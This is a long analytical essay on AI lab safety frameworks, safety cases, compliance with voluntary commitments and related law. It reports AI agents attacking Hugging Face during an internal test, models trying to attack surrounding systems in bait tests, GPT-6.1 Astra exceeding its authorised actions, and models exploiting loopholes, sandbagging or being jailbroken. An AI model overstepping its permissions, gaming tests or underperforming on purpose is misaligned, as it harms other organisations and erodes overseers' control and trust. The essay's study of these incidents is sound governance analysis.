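The clearest influence of earlier research on Anthropic's policy is in one of its tests. ARC Evals had been studying whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to unfamiliar obstacles, an ability it called autonomous replication and adaptation. In the first RSP, Anthropic made early signs of this ability one of two triggers for ASL-3. A model met the condition if it succeeded half the time on a list of tasks, and Anthropic said it had consulted ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano on the tests. By contrast, Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the American biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

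In its acknowledgements, METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content of RSPs, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. The research and the policy may therefore resemble each other because a small group of friends and colleagues wrote both, not because one influenced the other.

This explanation is largely right for Anthropic. The proposal and the policy came out of the same collaboration, so it makes little sense to ask which caused the other. The research was still useful, since ARC Evals had expertise in testing that Anthropic says it needed. But the same proposal might have had no effect if someone with no ties to Anthropic had published it.

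### How the idea spread

The small-group explanation works less well for Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, the company would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time its effective training compute doubled, and its safeguards would depend on the results. Anthropic's policy also tied testing to effective training compute, but used a fourfold increase.

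In a statement for the British government's AI summit that autumn, OpenAI said it preferred the name "Risk-Informed Development Policy" to "Responsible Scaling Policy" because capabilities can jump without much increase in scale. So OpenAI had evidently come across the idea, and it also changed what it borrowed. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* judged OpenAI's shorter testing interval wiser than Anthropic's, provided the company could stick to it, and welcomed additions such as safety drills.

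Governments then took the idea to companies with much weaker links to METR. The British government began urging labs to adopt what it called responsible capability scaling, and Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it would like every frontier developer to have such a policy. In May 2024, Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK Government, each company promised to publish a framework for measuring severe risks and to say when those risks would be intolerable. Each also promised that, in the most extreme circumstances, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

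The summit probably made a large difference. METR's first comparison of the policies, in August 2024, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its December 2025 comparison included nine more policies, all published after the Seoul summit. By then, four more companies had signed the summit's commitments, bringing the number that had promised a policy to 20. Twelve companies had published one. Samsung Electronics and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai were among the signatories that had not.

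Some of the later policies kept little of METR's original idea. All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployed models and some kind of accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight specify when the company would halt development. Cohere's policy concentrates on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination. The autonomous replication test that Anthropic had taken from ARC Evals spread less well than the policy structure around it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists autonomous replication as a subject for further research, outside the categories that trigger safeguards.

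Chinese companies provide a rough check on what labs might have written without METR. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, quote promises to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix problems promptly. None of the quoted promises ties a particular safeguard to a particular capability. A framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" followed in July 2025, but a nonprofit laboratory and a social enterprise wrote it as a model for developers to adopt.

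This suggests that labs will promise to test their models without much prompting, but will decide in advance how to respond to the results only if someone proposes it. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese law already required many developers to pass a security assessment before release, which may have made a voluntary policy seem unnecessary.

By 2026, conditional commitments were normal in the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them a key part of the labs' frameworks, and attention has moved to making the conditions match across labs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common thresholds for cyberattack, biology and automated AI research, partly because one company's safeguards achieve less if others don't have comparable ones.

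On 30 November, OpenAI proposed the same structure for the whole industry. Developers would agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities and show that their safeguards are sufficient before going further. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI said its own pause in September had set it back against competitors, and gave this as a reason for common standards. METR had tried to address that problem in 2023 by allowing a lab to continue if less careful rivals did, so long as the lab openly admitted that continuing was no longer safe.

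### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers usually start with one broad claim, such as "This aircraft is acceptably safe to fly in civilian airspace." They break it into narrower claims about each hazard, explain why those claims would establish the broad one, and support each one with tests, calculations or records. This structure lets a reviewer challenge a specific step.

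Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 and now requires them for offshore oil and gas installations. They came to frontier AI through two papers in 2024. Clymer and colleagues set out the kinds of argument a developer could use in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Both papers justified the idea by citing its use in older industries.

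Safety cases spread quickly among researchers and appeared in some company policies. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme in 2024 and based several worked sketches on Clymer and colleagues' categories. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) links the two papers to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's decisions to include safety cases in their frameworks. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), called for an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

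OpenAI went further in September 2026, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that anyone could yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

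Under the guidelines, several senior managers would review each case and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese-language news report. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. The managers' performance reviews would also cover safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has now introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release.

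Research probably shaped the form of this policy, but an accident determined its timing. The 2024 papers had made the term familiar to AI researchers, and OpenAI defined it in much the same way. OpenAI took no comparable public step until two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It could also have borrowed the idea directly from aviation or nuclear power, both of which it mentions, so the papers may have mattered less than their dates suggest. A method was already available when OpenAI suddenly needed one, as the reactor study was after Three Mile Island.

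### What did safety cases lose on the way?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers adopted the name but left out much of the method. They identify three main omissions.

The most serious difference between AI safety cases and those in older industries is how they connect to the system's design. In older industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired. Developers write most AI safety cases at the end, to justify a deployment, and rely on tests that failed to find a problem. An aircraft is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. They also run tests, such as firing birds into the engines, but a test flight without a crash would not be enough to show that the aircraft is safe.

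AI safety cases also tend to skip hazard analysis, the systematic search for events that could cause harm. Researchers usually begin with a few frightening capabilities and ask whether the model has them. Clymer and colleagues, for example, limited their analysis to catastrophes causing billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask how this limit applies to a model whose slightly wrong goals could cause either small or very large harms. Researchers who consider only the large harms may overlook the fault until too late.

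The remaining loss is in the reasoning that connects test results to safety claims. One published sketch bases its claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly on test results, without explaining why they would justify it. A model might fail the tests because it lacks the ability, because the evaluators used poor prompts, or because it deliberately underperformed. A proper argument would have to rule out the last two explanations.

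These criticisms are persuasive about the published sketches, although Feakins and colleagues have a professional interest in labs adopting their field's methods. They concede that some of those methods, such as mathematical proofs of software, will probably not work for large neural networks. Their own example is a theoretical diagram that isn't based on a real model. Until someone produces a full safety case for a frontier model, nobody can tell whether the older method makes the model safer or only makes the safety case longer. British engineers call the second outcome "paper safety", in which a safety case merely rubber-stamps a decision.

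OpenAI's guidelines partly make up for the first loss because they apply during training. But according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI's November post describes reviews at all the later stages too. It isn't clear whether a single argument covers all the stages, as Feakins and colleagues would want, or whether each stage has a separate file.

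### The risk-management criticism of 2023

Within weeks of the first RSP, someone helping to write AI standards at ISO and CEN-CENELEC had made a similar complaint. He compared METR's five questions with ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, and concluded that RSPs lacked most of what other dangerous industries do to manage risk.

In conventional risk management, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then searches for everything that could go wrong, estimates each event's likelihood and severity, and adds safeguards until the total risk falls below the limit. An RSP starts partway through this process, with a capability. One threshold at the time was a model that would enable most people with a life sciences degree to make a biological weapon. The critic asked whether it would be fine if only 10% of them could. Nobody can answer that without a stated limit on risk,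 because it's unclear what the threshold was supposed to achieve.

He had two other major objections. The first was that RSPs had no systematic way to find unexpected dangers, like those behind the worst nuclear accidents, which surprised the people running the plants. The second was to the escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause", because every lab thinks it is more responsible than its rivals and could use the clause to keep going.

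As an alternative, he wanted labs to build on existing risk-management standards and use the detailed work on RSPs to fill in the details. An independent body would choose forecasters, risk experts and AI experts without conflicts of interest to estimate how dangerous an ASL-3 model was. Their method would be public, but some of their answers would go only to a few relevant people, because sharing them more widely could add to the risk. He admitted that the existing ISO standards were weak and would need a lot of work before they suited general-purpose AI.

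Defenders of RSPs accepted part of this. On 26 October 2023, METR revised its proposal to say that voluntary commitments would not sufficiently contain the risks and were no substitute for regulation. Karnofsky also wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves. An Anthropic researcher argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that pause campaigners had no coherent policy, while good RSPs were concrete and a necessary first step.

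Another defender addressed the lack of a risk estimate more directly. He argued that thoroughly testing a model and finding that it can't do anything very dangerous is a fairly strong safety argument on its own. He expected this argument to fail eventually, as models became more capable. It has since failed in biology, where Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests.

Defenders also said that first versions would become more ambitious. The critic asked them to name any industry where that had happened within five years, and noted that aviation had needed decades and many crashes. Anthropic has since made its policy more transparent but dropped its promise to pause even if other labs do not, so the critic has been right so far about the most demanding commitment.

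The labs adopted some of the language of risk management. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, says the company drew on practices from other high-consequence industries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. But OpenAI wrote that document to cover its duties under Californian and European law, and those duties are a more likely reason for the citation than a critical essay from 2023. The labs responded much less to the essay's central demand, that they state a limit on risk.

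### Why don't labs state how much risk they accept?

Numerical risk limits are normal in some industries. American regulators expect a reactor design to suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, and the best plants now running have an estimated rate of about once in a million years. Such a limit specifies both the severity of an event and its probability. Purely as an illustration for AI, the critic suggested a limit of something like a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity, though few people would be happy with it.

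Labs have generally specified how severe a harm they want to prevent, but not how high a probability of it they would accept. In version 1.0 of its RSP, Anthropic defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gave no maximum chance of causing one. In the October 2024 version, it promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels", again without a number. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm.

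Judging by the capability thresholds that METR quotes in its December 2025 comparison, no frontier lab had published a limit on the probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2025. xAI and the start-up Magic rely more heavily on numbers than most companies, but their numbers are benchmark results. A rule that a model must refuse at least 95% of dangerous test questions, for example, sets a minimum test score, but the risk also depends on how many people ask such questions, how good the answers are and whether anyone can act on them.

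The commitments that companies signed in Seoul ask for thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, but most companies set thresholds for capabilities instead. Governments were also slow to define risk thresholds. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed to work on shared ones, but researchers were still proposing ways to define them in July 2026.

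One reason is that the science is immature. Microsoft says in its framework that it uses qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. This reason is convenient for the company, but a simple calculation shows that the difficulty is real. Suppose society will accept an average of 10 deaths a year from a kind of AI disaster that would kill a million people each time. The probability of such a disaster must then stay below 10 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000 a year. After *n* years without a disaster, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the yearly probability is below about 3/*n*. It would take about 300,000 years without a disaster to show with that confidence, from experience alone, that the limit was being met.

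Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by combining the measured failure rates of individual parts, as Rasmussen's team did. A language model has no comparable list of parts, so its developers must rely on expert judgement, and experts disagree widely. In 2023 the critic asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Their answers were several times higher than 1%, and as high as 5%. The defender who trusted Anthropic's tests put the overall risk under that policy below 1%. The defender and the people polled were answering somewhat different questions, and the poll was small and informal, but neither figure is a sound basis for a rule.

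A lab also has reasons to avoid setting a numerical limit on risk, even if it could calculate one. If a company publicly accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe, newspapers will report that figure and it will probably come up in court. If the company chooses 1 in 10 million, it can't show that it complies. No lab has given these reasons, but they would explain why companies that publish hundreds of test scores don't publish a limit on risk.

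British safety law offers an alternative to relying on a single risk figure. A company must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Karnofsky describes a somewhat similar aim for RSPs, which is to get the most risk reduction for each unit of harm to the business. The British rule is stricter because a company must keep adding safeguards past the point where costs and benefits are about equal. A lab could apply the rule by comparing safeguards, without first estimating the total chance of disaster. Feakins and colleagues recommend the principle for AI, but someone outside the company would still have to judge when a safeguard's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

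### What did the successful ideas have in common?

Conditional commitments and safety cases both gave labs a structure and let them decide how strict to make it. A lab could adopt either one before solving any hard technical problem. The first RSP put off defining ASL-4, and OpenAI treats the full safety case as a distant goal. Both also suited people who disagreed about the danger. For example, someone who thinks a model is harmless expects its safety case to be easy to write.

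Freedom to choose can't be the whole explanation, because ISO 31000 also lets a company set its own limit on risk. But the company has to state that limit, so anyone can object to it or ask for proof. With a conditional commitment, a lab can use a word such as "significantly" and wait to decide what it means until a model is close to meeting the condition.

Who proposed an idea also mattered. METR was already testing models for labs and could talk to their staff while they drafted their policies. The risk-management critic knew more about standards in other industries but, judging by the public record, had no comparable role in writing a lab's policy. RAND's security levels are a partial exception to the pattern, since they list specific and often expensive measures. But RAND had interviewed many of the labs' staff, and each lab could still choose which level to aim for and when.

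## Do the labs follow the standards they have adopted?

It is hard for outsiders to show that a lab has broken its own rules when the lab can decide what those rules mean. Suppose a lab promises that no more than 50 employees can access its model weights. Anyone can read the promise, but only someone with access to the lab's systems can check whether the lab keeps it. Even if the lab does, a thief could get the weights through a careless supplier. It therefore takes different evidence to establish what a lab has promised, whether it has kept the promise, and whether keeping it lowers the risk.

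### What do the policies promise?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They published the assessment in December 2025 and later revised it. The revised scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

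Stelling and colleagues took the criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries to AI. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept of each kind, such as a number of deaths from biological weapons. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well and 100% if nothing is missing. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will". The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be and gave the four areas equal weight.

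| Area | What it covers | Median | Best company | Best clauses combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known dangers, new dangers, and how each could cause harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Limits on risk, and measurable thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what the company publishes | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

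The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best clause any of the twelve wrote for each criterion. Its overall score would be 54%, three times the median.

The frameworks score highest on rules for deciding whether a model may go ahead, where ten of the twelve score at least 50%. They score lowest on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet, where no company scores above 10%. Measures against losing control of a model are nearly as weak, with a median score of 6%.

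A benchmark from nuclear power or aviation may be unfair to AI companies. Those industries had decades to develop their methods, and some of them, such as calculating the probability of a catastrophe, may not yet work for language models. Stelling and colleagues accept part of this objection and call their benchmark "aspirational". Their best answer to it is the 54% figure, because that figure includes only clauses that some company has already published.

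One weakness of that answer is that the best clause for 16 of the 65 criteria comes from outside the group of five leading developers. A company that doesn't train the most dangerous models gives up little by promising strict controls on them. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, partly because it promises annual outside audits. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, as the assessment discloses.

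The scores can also make a company look better than it is, because Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process but did not judge how good the process is. A lab would still get credit for setting a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gives the newest comparable grades. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks, but a panel of independent experts did the grading, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. These grades are more useful here than the index's overall grades, which also depend on matters such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now.

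The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic did so in its February rewrite. A lab can avoid breaking a promise by removing it before it becomes hard to keep, so a clean compliance record can be misleading.

### What happened to the White House commitments?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models, protecting weights and reporting what models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these commitments by the end of 2024.

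The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

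The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did well on indicators that already suited their interests. For example, all 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half the companies made no models that produce either.

Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report faults and 17% on securing model weights, the lowest average. (The paper also gives 22.9% for weight security, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies scored zero on weight security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each meeting two of the three indicators.

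A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company left its weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its weights very well and still score zero because it kept quiet about it, perhaps for good security reasons. The White House had also asked for this commitment from some companies that mostly don't develop models.

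The method can also give companies too much credit, because Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own documents without inspecting anything. Anthropic earned the point for insider threats by describing a programme, but the description doesn't show how well the programme works. The 17% therefore measures disclosure. It still counts somewhat against the companies that disclosed nothing about their security, since the other five disclosed something.

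It is also unclear how much the commitments changed what companies do. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fit the commitments better. They want companies to report what they did differently because of a commitment, which would be much more informative than a list of good practices.

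The table compares the scores of companies that appear in more than one assessment. A dash means that the company was not assessed.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | White House commitments, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 67% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 77% |
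| Microsoft | 18% | – | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | – | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | D | – |
| Nvidia | 16% | – | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | – | 43% |

The rankings are similar, but this is weak evidence that companies with good policies follow them, because all three assessments reward a company for writing things down.

### Why did OpenAI limit GPT-6 Astra?

A decision that costs a lab money is better evidence of its conduct than a document is. OpenAI made such a decision in the summer of 2026 about Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra.

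OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. It must also have sufficient safeguards while developing a Critical model, "irrespective of deployment plans". A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

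On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and set up monitoring of the model's reasoning for signs of dangerous actions.

By 1 September, OpenAI was sure that Astra was its first Critical model. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI also judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release, and it released Astra broadly two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

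OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also block ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. These limits were a real sacrifice, but a much smaller one than keeping the model off the market.

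The written policy seems to have influenced what OpenAI did. OpenAI had defined Critical before it had such a model, and it used the same definition on 7 August and 1 September. It also tightened controls during development, as the framework requires. Without that rule, it might have waited to tighten them until it was preparing the release.

But the policy left OpenAI a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues had noticed that the framework described security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI therefore had to decide which measures would be enough while it was building the model, and then it judged its own work. Stelling and colleagues also read the framework as a commitment to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold if safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI stopped some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. Outsiders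 can't tell whether this kept the commitment, because that depends on when the controls became adequate. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names the July attack on Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra as two developments that "added urgency" to the company's work on safeguards. OpenAI also used the attack to design a new test. Researchers took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the agents had misbehaved and added bait, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

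Outside pressure may also have played a part. The US government had put two of Anthropic's models under export controls in June, and the Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to Sol. OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it sold advanced hacking abilities to everyone.

Most likely, the framework led to the Critical label and the controls during development, while the attack made OpenAI move faster and shaped some of the safeguards. Astra would have met the definition of Critical without the attack, but the attack would probably have led OpenAI to tighten its training and testing even without a framework.

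The attack on another company also shows how a lab can follow its policy and still cause harm. The framework's summary requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet given any model that label in July, so it may have broken none of these rules. The company believes the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the attack, but the agents were running in an internal test.

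### Why did it shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI's decision about the next version was probably more expensive. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the actions and systems it was authorised to use.

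Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had publicly treated this as a measure of quality when it praised the first Astra for staying within its scope. The framework also gave OpenAI a reason to stop. OpenAI counts unauthorised actions by the model itself as one of two ways a Critical model could cause severe cyber harm, and a successor to Astra would presumably be at least as capable as the first.

However, the news came within days of OpenAI's September pause in training, when the company was under heavy scrutiny. Releasing a less obedient model then would have been bad for business under any policy. The test result was the immediate cause, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the framework required OpenAI to act on it or managers just thought a release unwise. The case that the framework determined the decision would be much stronger if OpenAI had written down a pass mark before the tests.

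The AI safety start-up Gray Swan has since tested how often models exploit loopholes to get a good score without doing the task. A newer version of Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate, 0.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. This is encouraging, although cheating on a task is a different fault from exceeding one's permissions.

### Promises that companies broke

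The clearest lapse at another lab is xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's test results. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed in its framework to sharing such results. The framework was still a draft that July, which partly excuses the lapse.

A change to xAI's framework is more worrying. The draft set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them on cybersecurity tests. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, published in August. It may have had a good technical reason, but the change meant that a model already on sale no longer exceeded the company's stated limits. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

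Stelling and colleagues name six other companies that signed the Seoul commitments but did not publish the framework they had promised: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none. This kind of failure is easy to prove because the companies had promised to publish something.

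A lapse inside a lab is much harder to find. Anthropic's biological classifiers failed to cover some vendor traffic for almost a year, and the public knows about it because Anthropic reported it. A company that never looked for such a gap, or found one and kept quiet, would appear to have a better record, so counting known lapses is a poor way to rank labs.

### Does following a policy make models safer?

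Labs sometimes act on their conditional commitments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported adding stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon. It also identifies important gaps in the evidence about how well such safeguards work in the real world. Developers replace their models quickly, and attackers keep changing their methods.

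For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested safeguards directly by trying to make four models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

The two models whose safeguards held came from the companies with the highest framework scores, but four models are too few to show that good policies produce good safeguards. Taking misuse seriously may instead lead a company both to write a better policy and to hire more people to build defences.

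Gray Swan's testers hid malicious instructions in material that a model had to read, and gave themselves up to 15 attempts. They succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, and 94.3% of the time against the least resistant, an Nvidia model. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated on 62.8% of the tasks in the loophole test. A single score for Google's framework could not have predicted both results, and the frameworks mostly deal with rarer and more severe dangers than these.

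For those dangers, there may never be enough accidents to compare companies that follow their policies with those that don't. The best available evidence will probably come from people the lab does not control repeatedly trying to break each safeguard. iAfrica notes that most public data on model safety still comes from developers' own tests.

### Which records would settle the rest?

An outside researcher can establish what a policy says, when a company changed it, whether a promised document exists and how a released model responds to attacks. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify what companies tell it. It doesn't try to assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

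Companies may also be publishing less. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score in an academic index of AI companies' transparency fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. The researchers also added indicators and companies, so the new method may explain part of the fall.

The missing evidence mostly exists inside the labs:

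| Open question | Records that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Did OpenAI stop all the Astra work that fell short of its new controls? | Logs of computing jobs, and the date each control started working |
| Did the framework keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market? | The pass mark set before the tests, and the internal safety group's advice |
| Does a lab limit access to its weights? | Access logs, and the results of an outside team's attempt to steal the weights |
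| Do safeguards cover every route to a model? | A comparison of all traffic with the traffic that the classifiers checked |
| Does a safeguard reduce misuse? | Results of repeated outside attacks, and counts of detected misuse before and after |

The lab would not have to publish these records, because an embedded evaluator or auditor could read them and report the answer. Much would depend on the reviewer's instructions, though. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with those instructions could confirm that the lab had run every required test without saying whether the tests were any good.

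Records of what a lab did would also be more reliable than records of why. A log can show when a training run stopped. Managers who stopped it partly because of bad publicity may mention only the safety policy in the minutes, especially if they expect a court or a regulator to read them.

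## Did standards research shape the law?

Regulators need legal authority to read a lab's internal records, and in July 2023 no American or European law gave them that authority for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published that month, contained the fullest early list of what such a law might require. Three years later, the EU, California, New York and Illinois had all adopted rules that resemble parts of that list.

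The paper has 24 listed authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it warns that not all of them endorse every claim. It proposed four minimum standards:

- Developers assess each model for dangerous capabilities, and for how well they can control it, before deployment.
- Outside experts examine the model independently.
- The assessed risk determines whether and how the developer deploys the model, from no restrictions at all to no deployment.
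- Developers keep watching for new information after deployment, and repeat the assessment if they learn something significant.

Anderljung and colleagues did not expect self-regulation alone to make labs comply. They considered giving a government authority the power to investigate and fine developers. They also considered requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one, but only for activities with a real chance of large-scale harm.

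| Proposal of July 2023 | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Underlying duties apply since 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Risk assessment before deployment | Required, for four named risks and any others the developer identifies | Required, by the developer's own published method | Much as in California | Much as in California |
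| Outside scrutiny | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The developer discloses how far it used any | Much as in California | An independent audit every year |
| Deployment tied to the assessment | The developer proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable | The developer explains how it uses assessments in the decision | Much as in California | The developer's own framework governs |
| Monitoring afterwards | Continuing monitoring; serious incidents reported within 2 to 15 days | Incidents reported within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Incidents reported within 72 hours | Incidents reported within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
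| Enforcement powers | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Licence | None | None | None | None |

The EU code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, still has to comply with the Act another way. The main duties in the three state laws fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

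The law therefore includes some form of all four proposed standards and the enforcement powers, but not licensing. This resemblance is only weak evidence that the paper influenced the law, because regulators have long required drug companies and aircraft manufacturers to test products, submit to outside checks and report accidents. Anderljung and colleagues cite both industries as models, and a legislator who had never read the paper could have arrived at much the same list. The details are stronger evidence of influence, and they reached the law by two routes.

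### From lab policy to statute

Anderljung and colleagues described the familiar progression from company practice to formal standard to law. Published safety frameworks went from company practice to law without a standards organisation first turning them into a formal standard. METR proposed them in 2023, Anthropic and then other labs adopted them, and California made them compulsory in a statute that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025.

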